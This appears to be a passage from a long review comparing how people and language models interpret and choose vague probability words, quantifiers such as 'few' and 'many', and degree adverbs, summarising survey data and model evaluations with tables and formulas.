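Choosing a phrase whose average reading matches the intended chance removes the first term, the average error, but leaves the second, the spread among readers. In Kucharski's data, "realistic possibility" has a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20.5 points, the largest of the 19 phrases. If a writer uses it for an event with a 57% chance, the average reading is exactly right, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 20.5 points. "Likely" has a mean of 72.6%, so it overstates the same chance by almost 16 points on average, but its typical error is smaller, at 18.7 points, because readers agree more about it. The typical error for "better than even" is only 6.9 points.

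A larger survey doesn't reduce the disagreement between participants. With 5,174 participants, the standard error of the mean for "realistic possibility" is only about 0.3 percentage points, but a tenth of them still answered 25% or less and another tenth 80% or more. Knowing the participants' nationality or age wouldn't help much either. Kucharski found that Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as British participants' estimates, and that differences between age groups were similarly small.

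### "Few", "many" and "most"

Wark's respondents were less willing to define words for amounts. Forty per cent of them rejected giving "many" a numerical range, and 28% rejected giving "few" one. The most frequent range was 10 to 1,000 for "many" and 2 to 4 for "few". These ranges are counts, so the percentages they represent depend on the size of the group. Two to four patients are 20% to 40% of a group of 10, but 3% to 7% of the 60 participants in the drug trial. Ramotowska and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Newstead and others as evidence that low quantifiers such as "few" can have different thresholds for different sets. Expectations also matter, as in Schöller and Franke's muffin scenario.

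Ramotowska and colleagues removed most of these influences by using invented words. A participant read a sentence such as "Many of the gleerbs are fizzda", then a second one giving a percentage, such as "20% of the gleerbs are fizzda", and judged whether the first was true. Each person judged 250 pairs, 50 for each of five quantifiers. For each person, the researchers then separately estimated the percentage at which the judgement changed, how gradual the change was, and how often the person made a mistake.

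People still disagreed, although nobody could have had expectations about gleerbs. The average threshold for "many" was 43.9%, but the analysis divided the 71 participants into four groups:

| Number of people | "Few" is true below | "Many" is true above | "Most" is true above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34.5% | 21.5% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 53.7% | 62.1% |
| 25 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| 30 | 44.6% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

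The group of six would accept both "few" and "many" at 30%, while the group of ten would accept neither at 45%. The groups are small, and the researchers used them to interpret the differences rather than to determine how many kinds of reader there are.

A threshold is the point at which someone begins to accept a word, not the amount a reader infers from it. When Schöller and Franke asked participants to guess an amount, the average guesses were well above 43.9%. Scoring a model's use of "many" against readers' expectations requires guesses like these. If thresholds were the standard, a model that wrote "many" for 44% would look well calibrated, although readers would probably expect more.

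None of these researchers asked about "almost no participants" or "largely". The closest phrase they tested is "almost no chance", which at least nine in ten of Kucharski's participants placed at 10% or below. If people read "almost no participants" in the same way, the phrase is too strong for 9 people in 60 (15%).

### Adverbs as multipliers

Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that an adverb of degree multiplies the value of the adjective after it. If $v$ is how favourable a word seems, with 0 as neutral, and $m$ is a number belonging to the adverb, then

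$$v(\text{adverb} + \text{adjective}) = m_{\text{adverb}} \times v(\text{adjective})$$

Suppose, with invented values, that "good" is worth 2 and "bad" −3, and that "slightly" multiplies by 0.5 and "extremely" by 1.5. Then "slightly good" is worth 1 and "extremely good" 3, while "slightly bad" is worth −1.5 and "extremely bad" −4.5. If adverbs work this way, "extremely" should take a phrase three times as far from neutral as "slightly" does, whichever adjective follows. Cliff checked the hypothesis against ratings from an earlier study, and they supported it. Tabach summarises Cliff's later paper, *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), as showing that such adverbs can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's perceived intensity.

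Mosteller and Youtz found a similar rule for probability words. Adding "very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and adding a negative prefix such as "un-" puts it half the original distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, "very likely" should mean 85% and "unlikely" 15%. Kucharski's data allow a rough check, though they use "highly" instead of "very".

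| Phrase | Starting phrase and its mean | Rule's prediction | Mean in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | Likely, 72.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Unlikely | Likely, 72.6% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| Highly unlikely | Unlikely, 19.0% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Improbable | Probable, 71.4% | 14.3% | 13.4% |

The rule's prediction is off by more than about a point only for "unlikely". The rule also correctly implies that opposites do not add up to 100%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, likewise found positive expressions closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except in phrases with the word "chance". But the halving rule needs a scale with an end, so it does not obviously apply to "very expensive".

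Later ratings give less support to fixed multipliers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, repeatedly showed people four words or phrases and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. They used the choices to score each phrase from −1 to 1. Degree adverbs changed the score of a positive word by 0.20 on average, whereas negators such as "not" changed it by 0.93. In roughly a third of the phrases, the adverb made no perceptible difference. The same adverb could also have different effects on different words, which is hard to reconcile with a single multiplier. However, these scores measure how positive a phrase seems, not what else readers infer from it. A reader might infer fewer side effects from "very well tolerated" than from "well tolerated" without finding it much more positive.

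*Intensifiers and Hedges in Questionnaire Items and the Lexical Invisibility Hypothesis* discusses a claim by Gaskell, Wright and O'Muircheartaigh that people answering surveys mostly fail to notice extreme intensifiers. If this is also true of ordinary reading, Bennett and Goodman's price experiment probably overstates the effect of a single "incredibly", because their participants could compare one intensifier with another.

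### Base rates and severity

Ulmer and colleagues also report that in experiments by Wallsten and others (1986), people took the same expression to mean a higher chance for a common event than for a rare one. A "likely" headache therefore suggests a higher number than a "likely" case of liver failure. This is reasonable if readers treat the word as evidence to combine with what they already know.

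Severity can shift estimates in the opposite direction. Ulmer and colleagues credit Weber and Hilton (1990) and later researchers with showing that, among equally common events, people infer a higher chance for the more serious one. Participants in one experiment took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia. One explanation is that speakers tend to soften bad news out of politeness, so listeners adjust the chance upwards. Serious side effects are often also rare, and rarity lowers the estimate while severity raises it, so a norm for "possible" or "likely" that ignores context could be too high or too low.

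The size of these effects in practice is less clear. Mosteller and Youtz count context among the mild influences on average meanings. Wark found that the most frequent answers for phrases in sentences were within 10 points of those for the phrases alone. However, each phrase appeared in only one sentence, as Wark acknowledged, so the design could not show whether the same word meant a higher number for a common event than for a rare one.

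### The same share with opposite implications

A phrase's direction, meaning what it draws attention to, is separate from the amount it expresses. If 4 of 60 participants had side effects, both "a few participants had side effects" and "few participants had side effects" fit the result. "A few" draws attention to the four people and sounds like a warning, so the sentence might continue "and doctors should tell patients about them". "Few" draws attention to how small the number is, so a more natural continuation would be "so doctors can reassure patients".

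Probability expressions have direction too. In Kucharski's quiz, "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" both had a median of 5%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 1% to 20% for each. But "There is a remote chance of liver damage" emphasises the risk, while "Liver damage is highly unlikely" plays it down. A calibration score based on these numbers would not distinguish between the two sentences. Similarly, a model could write "few" about side effects in answers that favour a drug and "a few" in answers that don't, without changing its score.

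Negative phrases may also be harder to interpret. Ramotowska and colleagues' participants made more mistakes with "few" than with "many". According to Petridis and colleagues, Smithson and others found that people translate negative probability expressions into numbers less precisely than positive ones. The difference is slight in Kucharski's quiz, where the standard deviation is 11.3 points for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely". People in the quiz disagreed slightly less about "improbable" than about "probable".

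### Official scales and whether readers follow them

Some organisations use scales to define their probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has one, and US intelligence agencies have another in a 2015 directive.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | – | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
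| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | – | 95–99% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale but not on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Some definitions match ordinary usage well, such as the American range for "almost no chance", which is exactly the range of the middle half of Fagen-Ulmschneider's answers. The American definition of "unlikely" fits less well. Its range starts at 20%, but at least half of Kucharski's participants put the word at 20% or lower. British intelligence defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to 50%, but at least half of those participants answered 60% or more.

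People who know a scale do not always use it. Fagen-Ulmschneider describes a study in which 23 NATO officers put numbers on sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers knew Kent's scale, but the researchers concluded that they were not using it. The sample was small, and the severity of an invasion might have changed the numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues studied a larger group from the general population. Petridis and colleagues report that this group's interpretations matched official guidelines less well for negative expressions than for positive ones.

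The IPCC's definitions may be partly responsible for the mismatch. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) derived ranges for the climate vocabulary from the meanings people already gave the phrases, choosing the ranges that produced the most agreement. They found these ranges more effective than the IPCC's.

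## What numbers models attach to the words: tests of interpretation

Researchers can test language models the same way they test people, by giving them a word and asking for a number, a judgement about whether the word fits, or an action such as changing a setting. For probability words, large recent models answer much as the average person does. The results for quantifiers are older and less favourable, and the evidence on degree adverbs comes mainly from one experiment on one model.

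### Probability words on their own

In the broadest of these tests, from August 2026, Petridis and colleagues had 19 models place eleven expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. The models included small open ones such as Llama 3 8B as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary trials. Each model rated each expression ten times.

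The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. The models also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Between those points their numbers were higher than people's, most of all for "possible". For the other words, the size of the shift is easiest to see in pairs of opposites:

| Pair | Sum of the human averages | Sum of the models' averages | Difference |
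|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.9 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 7.3 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 10.7 |

The models' sums are closer to 100 than people's, but that doesn't make their numbers a better guide to what readers will infer. If the human figures are right, the models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" are about 5 points too high on average.

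Some of this gap may come from the choice of human figures, since Mosteller and Youtz published theirs in 1990. In Kucharski's more recent quiz, the averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 91.6, which would reduce the difference from 10.7 points to about 4. But "improbable" and "probable" add up to 84.8 in the quiz, so the difference for that pair would hardly change.

Tests by Petridis and colleagues support the finding that models give higher numbers than people do for both negative expressions, such as "unlikely", and positive ones. In their abstract, the researchers emphasise the upward bias for negative expressions, but it exceeded the bias for positive ones by an average of only 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9. This difference was on the border of statistical significance, and the researchers call it suggestive.

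A second prompt asked for a short explanation along with the number. Most models then gave more consistent answers, but the upward shift remained. Explaining also caused some new errors. GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale in at least one run and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. GPT-OSS 20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the exact text of the prompt. Several of the larger models varied more on "possible" when they had to explain their answers, perhaps because they used different senses of the word in different runs.

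### A less favourable verdict from similar results

In *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) summarises a study that he and his colleagues published in *npj Complexity*. He writes that models tend to agree with people on extremes such as "impossible" but diverge sharply on words such as "maybe". As an illustration, he says a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance while a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

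In the preprint *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared models' probability estimates with those of the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. They placed 17 expressions in short contexts and collected 15 answers per expression from each model. GPT-4's median was the same as people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It differed by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt", and by 15 points for "likely".

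In the study's statistical test, GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of the 17 expressions and GPT-3.5 on 11. Some of these differences were modest, such as the 5-point gap between GPT-3.5 and people on "probable". GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4, the more capable model, in most of the comparisons.

The language of the prompt mattered more for some phrases. Switching from English to Chinese moved the median for "we doubt" by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 points in GPT-3.5. Translation may explain much of this. ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the survey's participants by 40 points on "we doubt" but was close to them on most other phrases, so the Chinese phrase may not mean quite the same thing as the English one.

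The preprint offers little support for Kejriwal's further claim that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made the estimates more rigid. Answers to both versions varied less than people's answers did, and the only notable difference between the versions was for "probably" in GPT-4, where the medians were identical.

Both research groups found that models match people at the ends and the midpoint of the scale and differ by several points in between. In their summaries, Petridis and colleagues stress the match, while Kejriwal stresses the differences. The larger gaps in the preprint may reflect its older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released by 2023. Kejriwal suggests that models average over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, but neither group tested this explanation.

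Models are also better at giving a sensible number for a word than at reasoning with it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on logical inferences that depend on expressions of probability. Their accuracy ranged from 20.2% to 81.8%. On another measure, only nine models scored above the 0.5 expected from random answers. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

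### When the model already knows the answer

In ordinary text, a word like "likely" qualifies a claim, and the model may have information about whether that claim is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this information changes how a model interprets the word.

The researchers first used claims that no outsider could check, in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." They asked how probable Maria thinks it is, so the only guide to the answer was the word "likely". They wrote 60 such claims, combined them with 14 expressions, and showed the sentences to 94 people and ten models.

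They then made another 60 claims from 30 easy quiz questions, using the correct answer for a true claim and a wrong answer for a false one. These claims can be checked, for example "The capital city of Peru is Lima." The expressions and the question about the speaker stayed the same. If a model takes its number only from the speaker's word, its average should be the same for true and false claims. A gap between the two averages measures how far the model's own knowledge affects its reading. People answered the same questions, which shows how much of this effect is normal for people.

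Most models did well on the uncheckable claims. The researchers scored each answer by the percentage of people who gave the same answer for that expression. For example, if 30% of people answered 90 for "very likely", an answer of 90 would score 30. The average person scored 17.6, and someone who always gave the most popular answer would have scored 27.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, while two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1 and 8.1.

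Typical answers score higher on this measure, and people's answers vary more than models' do, so a score above the average person's does not mean that GPT-4 understands the words better than people do. But GPT-4's average for an expression was also close to the human average, differing by 4.6 points, compared with 8.9 points for an individual person.

On the quiz claims, all ten models agreed less with the human answers. Their scores fell by an average of 4.3, compared with 0.9 for people. The six best models gave numbers that averaged 7 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. If that figure is an average across the six models, this word alone accounts for about half of the overall difference.

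An average over all the claims can hide this effect, because numbers that are too high for true claims and too low for false ones can cancel out. On the quiz claims, GPT-4's average error fell from 4.6 to 3.8 points even though it agreed with people less often.

The effect also appeared in 400 further claims from a set of science questions. All the models except Gemma 2B gave significantly higher numbers for true claims, with gaps from 5.9 points in OLMo 7B to 17.3 in Llama 3 70B. The researchers had originally taken each model's single most probable answer. When they also took account of the probabilities of other answers, the gap remained, at about 11 to 12 points in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 28 in the older ChatGPT model.

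Using one's own knowledge of the facts is a mistake here because the question was what the speaker believed, and Maria's confidence that the capital of Peru is Quito doesn't depend on whether she is right. It can be reasonable when judging how likely an event is, and people seem to do it when they take "likely" to mean a higher chance for common events than for rare ones. The mistake matters when a model summarises somebody else's findings. In an example from June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable", and asked for headlines. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism.

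These results are from models now more than two years old. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models, but they presented the words on their own, not in claims, so their good 2026 results do not show that the problem has gone away.

### Exact and vague quantifiers

In October 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared exact and vague quantifiers in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*. They asked, for example, whether many balls are yellow if 234 of 500 are yellow. Other questions used "few", "more than half" or "less than half", and the questions covered ten kinds of object and totals from 10 to 1,000. For each quantifier, they estimated the share at which the answers switched between "no" and "yes".

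Zhang and colleagues compared 15 models with 362 people who had passed an attention check. The models' thresholds were generally closer to people's for the exact quantifiers than for "many" and "few". The researchers had expected the opposite, because models learn from how people use words, and only usage determines what "many" means. The result is less surprising given that "more than half" has the same 50% threshold for everyone, so a model can get close to people's answers by doing the arithmetic correctly.

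People's threshold for "many" stayed at roughly the same percentage whatever the total, but in many of the models the threshold for vague quantifiers fell as the total rose. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this difference, but it would arise if a model was partly responding to the count. For example, a model that regarded 100 of anything as "many" would have a threshold of 50% for 200 balls and 10% for 1,000. The questions stated the total, which encouraged people to think in percentages. On this evidence, a model might accept "many patients" more readily in a large trial than in a small one with the same percentage of side effects.

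Artificial questions about yellow balls may not reflect how people use quantifiers in real text. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon and colleagues, November 2023) introduced QuRe, a collection of 744 Wikipedia sentences that originally contained percentages. Annotators replaced a percentage in each sentence with one of 15 words. For example, "4% Hispanic" in a description of a neighbourhood's population became "few Hispanic".

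On average, the annotators used "few" for 7% and "some" for about 22%, so the 15% in the drug trial lies about halfway between the two. They used "most" for 69% and "all" for 89%, so people use even a quantifier with an exact definition loosely. Three annotators labelled each sentence, and their agreement was only fair. The averages describe the words people chose when they saw a percentage, and readers who see only the word may infer a different percentage.

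Li and colleagues used the sentences to test models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They compared two ways of getting a percentage $p$ from a quantifier $q$:

$$L_0(p \mid q) \propto E(q \to p) \qquad\qquad L_1(p \mid q) \propto E(p \to q)\cdot P(p)$$

$E(q \to p)$ is the model's score for whether the sentence with the quantifier implies the sentence with the percentage, and $P(p)$ is the percentage's estimated prior probability. The first method asks whether "Some apples are red" implies "30% of apples are red", which it doesn't. The second asks whether "30% of apples are red" implies "Some apples are red", which it does, and then reasons back to the percentage as a listener would. With no further training, the second method predicted the range of percentages about 20% better. The models therefore contained more information about quantifiers than the first method revealed,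 and a poor result in an interpretation test may partly reflect how researchers asked the question.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) used photographs in a newer test, *VAQUUM*. They collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described pictures of 2 to 100 objects. People's ratings gradually rose for "many" and fell for "few" as the number of objects increased. Three of the five models tested could usually give a rating from 0 to 100 when asked, but most of those ratings were at or near 0 or 100. The two LLaVA models also accepted "some" regardless of the number of objects, as if it meant only "at least one".

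### From "slightly" to "drastically"

In May 2026 Tabach tested degree adverbs by having Claude Haiku 4.5 act on them. The model received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of time with a software tool. The prompts differed only in the adverb and, in some runs, a stated starting share. Tabach did 6,620 runs, half at temperature 0, which makes the model's output nearly repeatable, and half at temperature 0.7, which allows more variation.

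At temperature 0 and with no starting share, the ten adverbs produced only five medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in all of their 30 runs. The stronger words gave 60% or more, with "dramatically" and "drastically" both at 70%. Apart from the low result for "moderately", the order largely followed Tabach's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.845. The higher temperature produced six medians and a correlation of 0.834, so a little randomness did not restore the finer distinctions between the adverbs.

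The 50% for "slightly" is hard to interpret because "slightly more" describes a change, and nobody can work out the new share without knowing the old one. Tabach suggests that the model picked the midpoint as a hedge. He also notes that he did not test the instruction without an adverb, so 50% may be what the model chooses for any request to increase something.

The runs with a starting share are more informative. Tabach tried ten starting shares from 0% to 89%. Overall, in separate calculations, the starting share accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranked results and the adverb for 8%. Part of this difference is inevitable, because an increase from 75% has to end above 75% whatever the adverb. The gap between weak and strong adverbs is better evidence. It was about 40 points when the starting share was 0% or 5%, but only 5 points at 50% and zero at 75%, although the share could still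 have risen by 25 points. For starting shares up to 25%, the adverb mattered more than the starting share.

When the starting share was 89%, the model left it unchanged in all 30 runs at temperature 0 with "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", usually with the explanation that the shares of time had to add up to 100%. It also made no change in 29 of 30 runs with "dramatically". With "drastically", which Tabach had placed in the same tier, it left the share unchanged in only two runs and raised it to about 91% in the rest. The weaker words always produced a small increase.

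The experiment tested one model on one task, with increases only, and no people did the same task. People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as interchangeable, and Tabach plans a survey to find out. The results are also weak evidence of how Claude Haiku 4.5 would interpret "incredibly well tolerated", because changing a number on instruction is a different task from inferring how good something is.

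### Why a good reading does not guarantee good use

In an interpretation test, a model is given a word and states the quantity it means. When a model writes, it starts with the quantity and chooses among many words, so its preferences among those words also affect the result. If its training favoured emphatic phrases, it might write "almost no" for shares much larger than the one it gives when asked what the phrase means.

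Petridis and colleagues had models turn a number into a word and then turn the word back into a number. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, and the answers of one of them, Mistral 7B, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Size seems to help, since Gemma 4 26B was off by 7.6 points and the 8B version by 20.7.

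Some error is unavoidable when a model uses only a few words. If the model converts its words back into only $k$ different numbers, its expected average error is at least $25/k$. GPT-5.4 returned nine numbers, which accounts for 2.8 of its 5 points of error. The large models were therefore quite consistent, but the task was easy because the prompt stated the number and the model only had to choose a word for it.

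Wong and colleagues found less consistency. They asked models for ratings, had them pick the most accurate statement from a list, and measured the probability the models gave each statement as a description of the picture. When the model Molmo picked from a list, its preference for "many" had a correlation of 0.28 with people's ratings. On the probability measure, the correlation was −0.17, so Molmo tended to favour "many" where people thought the word fitted less well. LLaVA-OneVision did better, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.52 on the same two tests. Both are small models from 2024, so larger ones may be more consistent.

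GPT-4o shows a similar contrast for probability words. In the test by Petridis and colleagues, it was off by only 7 points after translating a number into a word and back. Duan and colleagues instead fitted a value to each expression based on whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used that expression. "Very likely" received 0.36, compared with the 0.85 people assign it, and "likely" received 0, compared with 0.66. These values indicate that "likely" was a poor sign of a correct answer, regardless of the number GPT-4o would give for it when asked. They probably don't mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely", because the fitted values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests a relative scale.

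Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the model's estimate, because models assign the word a higher probability than people do. This is true only if a model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities when writing as when interpreting the word. If it interprets the word as 25% but writes it when the chance is about 10%, a patient who takes it to mean 20% will overestimate the risk.

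## Whether the chosen word fits the data or document supplied

A researcher can find out which chances a model calls "unlikely" by supplying the data and seeing which word the model picks. Researchers have run such tests with tables, photographs, scientific papers and lists of risk estimates. GPT-5.4 chose probability words well from a fixed list, but many models that summarise papers make broader claims than the papers do.

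### Turning risk estimates into words

In July 2026 Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether models can put a forecasting program's output into words. Each prompt listed 100 estimates of the same probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, as if a program had estimated it repeatedly. The subjects ranged from floods and cancer to gambling and sightings of the northern lights. The model had to choose one of seven probability expressions and one of seven phrases for how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers drew the estimates from 100 distributions, which combined ten central values between 5% and 95% with ten degrees of concentration.

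The main score takes the share of pairs of choices that are in the right order and lowers it for unused words:

$$\text{score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log w}{\log 7}$$

$J/J_{\max}$ is the share of pairs in the right order, and $w$ is the number of different words the model used. A model that always gives the same word scores 0, because $\log 1 = 0$. A model that picked at random from all seven words would score about 0.5, because half the pairs would be in the right order by luck.

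| Model | Probability expressions | Certainty phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 put its probability expressions in almost perfect order and always gave the same answer to the same prompt. But consistency doesn't show that an answer fits, since DeepSeek R1 7B was nearly as consistent in its choice of probability expression and had the lowest score. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model in the test, so its result is weak evidence about other models of its size.

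### What a score based on order can miss

Suppose one model chooses words that match the IPCC's definitions, while another always goes one word higher.

| True chance | Word that matches the IPCC's range | One word higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | very unlikely | unlikely |
| 15%, 25% | unlikely | about as likely as not |
| 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% | about as likely as not | likely |
| 75%, 85% | likely | very likely |
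| 95% | very likely | virtually certain |

Both models put every pair in the right order and use five of the seven words, so both score 0.83 (log 5 divided by log 7). But a reader who took each of the second model's words to mean the middle of its IPCC range would overestimate the chance by about 24 percentage points on average.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared each choice with the midpoint of a published range for that word. On average, GPT-5.4's words overstated the chance by 1 point, and its absolute error was 8 points. If the midpoints are those of the IPCC's ranges, even the best possible choices would be off by about 6 points, so GPT-5.4 had little room to improve. Seven of the other models had absolute errors between 24 and 41 points. Answering "about as likely as not" every time would have given an error of 25 points, which is about as good as or better than those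 seven models' results. All nine models tended to overstate the chance.

GPT-5.4 may still exaggerate at the ends of the scale. It used all seven words, although no central value was below 5% or above 95%. The IPCC reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for chances of at most 1% and "virtually certain" for chances of at least 99%. Exaggerations at opposite ends cancel out in the average. They also raise the main score, because a model that avoided both words could get at most 0.83. GPT-5.4's score fell to 0.79 when it had five words to choose from instead of seven.

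### Why the certainty scores are so low

No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty phrases. The models mostly chose moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the estimates. Every score in that column is lower than random choice among all seven phrases would produce, which suggests that the scoring method is partly responsible for the low scores.

The researchers ranked the distributions by a number $k$, which works like the size of the sample behind an estimate. A larger $k$ means that the estimates lie closer together, but their spread also depends on their mean $\mu$:

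$$\text{variance} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k+1}$$

The standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points with a central value of 5% and a $k$ of 50, and 4.0 points with a central value of 55% and a $k$ of 150. A model that called the first set of estimates more certain would be right about the spread, but the score would count the pair as wrongly ordered. When the researchers ranked the distributions by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, and three other models also passed 0.40.

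The penalty for unused phrases also lowers the scores. The standard deviations in the test ranged from about 0.7 to 7 points, so it is unclear which set of estimates a model should have called "completely uncertain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may lower the scores of models that deliberately avoid extreme language.

Even so, 0.57 is a poor result. To test whether the models had trouble working out the spread from a raw list, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues stated the central value and $k$ in the prompt, but no model improved. They conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic. That seems right for the probability expressions but is less clear for the certainty phrases, because the models still had to know that a larger "hypothetical sample size" means a narrower spread.

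### True sentences about tables

A model writing about data normally chooses both what to say and how to say it. Eida and colleagues allowed for this in their September 2026 test, STAT-TO-TEXT. They had GPT-5.5 invent 100 tables of 15 rows each, on subjects such as patients, employees and farms. Four other models each wrote 20 sentences about every table. Each model then wrote code to check its own sentences, seeing only the column headings so that it could not fit the code to particular figures.

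People then judged the sentences for 30 tables per model:

| Model | True according to the code, all tables | True according to people, 30 tables | Agreement between code and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.3% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Overall, the code and the people agreed on 91.2% of the sentences. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code had rejected a sentence that people judged true, so the accuracy figures are probably a little low. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's code in effect treated "most" as "all" when it rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because one employee had a rating of 3.8. Some tables also dropped out because a model failed to produce sentences or working code, so the accuracy figures cover 78 to 95 tables, depending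 on the model.

In this test, 8 rows out of 15 (53%) are enough to make "most" true. The annotators who labelled Wikipedia sentences for Li and colleagues used "most" for 69% on average, or about 10 rows out of 15. The code would give full marks to a model that always wrote "most" for 8 rows, even though the word would probably mislead readers.

Sentences about very small groups have a similar problem. In one example from Eida and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B wrote "No hypertension patient is a smoker" about a table with only one hypertension patient. Eight of its 20 sentences about that table make universal claims about groups of one or two people, although the prompt told the models to avoid such narrow conditions. The sentences are true, but a reader without the table would presumably imagine larger groups.

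The test also can't show which word a model would use for a given share. The models were free to pick easy facts, and Eida and colleagues report one accuracy figure for all quantifiers. They did not score "largely" or "almost no", which have no agreed threshold for code to check.

### Quantifiers for photographs

For vague quantifiers, people's ratings can replace a truth condition. In VAQUUM, Wong and colleagues compared people's ratings of sentences about 1,089 photographs with the probability that five image-reading models assigned to each sentence as an answer to a question about the photograph. Each sentence contained "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantifier.

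The question put to the models made a large difference. When it asked about the amount of the objects shown, the two LLaVA models gave "many" and "a lot of" higher probabilities as the number of objects rose, and people's ratings rose too. For "a lot of", the two models' probabilities had correlations of 0.52 and 0.54 with the ratings. But when the question was "How would you describe the image?", both models tended to favour "a lot of" whatever the number. InstructBLIP and Molmo favoured the sentence without a quantifier.

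People seldom ask a chatbot about amounts, so the second question is closer to ordinary use. A model might therefore choose quantifiers sensibly in a test but default to one phrase elsewhere. The evidence for this is limited, because the models were small and Wong and colleagues compared only six prepared sentences. The most probable phrase of the six may not be one that the model would write in a free description.

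People's ratings depended mainly on the number of objects, and slightly on how much of the picture the objects filled and how big such objects usually are. These three factors and differences between raters together explained only about half of the variation in the ratings.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used "a few", "some", "many" and "most" for increasing amounts, as people do. GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many" and wrote "some" instead, so it tended to understate amounts, whereas the LLaVA models overstated them. Its choices also varied by language, and in Greek it wrote mostly "a few" and "most", a preference Greek speakers did not share.

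### From papers to summaries

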